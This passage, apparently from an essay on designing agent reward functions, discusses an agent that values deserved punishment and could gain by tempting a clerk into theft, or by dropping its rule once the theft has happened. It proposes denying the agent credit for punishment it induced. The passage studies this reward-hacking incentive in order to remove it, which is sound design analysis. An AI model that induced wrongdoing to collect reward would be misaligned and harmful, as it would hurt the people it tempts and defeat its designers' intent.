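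But someone else might punish the clerk, as in Haeg's Treaty example, and an agent that values deserved punishment no matter who carries it out would still gain. The agent would also want to abandon the rule once the theft had happened, because punishing would then add 12.

A designer can separate the clerk's punishment from the agent's reward. The agent gets no credit for C when it has induced the wrong, no matter who punishes the clerk, but W, H and P still count. Tempting the clerk then lowers the agent's reward by 16 if a court punishes him and by 10 if it doesn't. The court can decide what the clerk deserves without giving the agent a reason to tempt anyone else. This rule can also define inducing broadly without the drawbacks of a broad ban. A government could still introduce the tax, but it would get no credit for punishing the people whom the tax had led to cheat.
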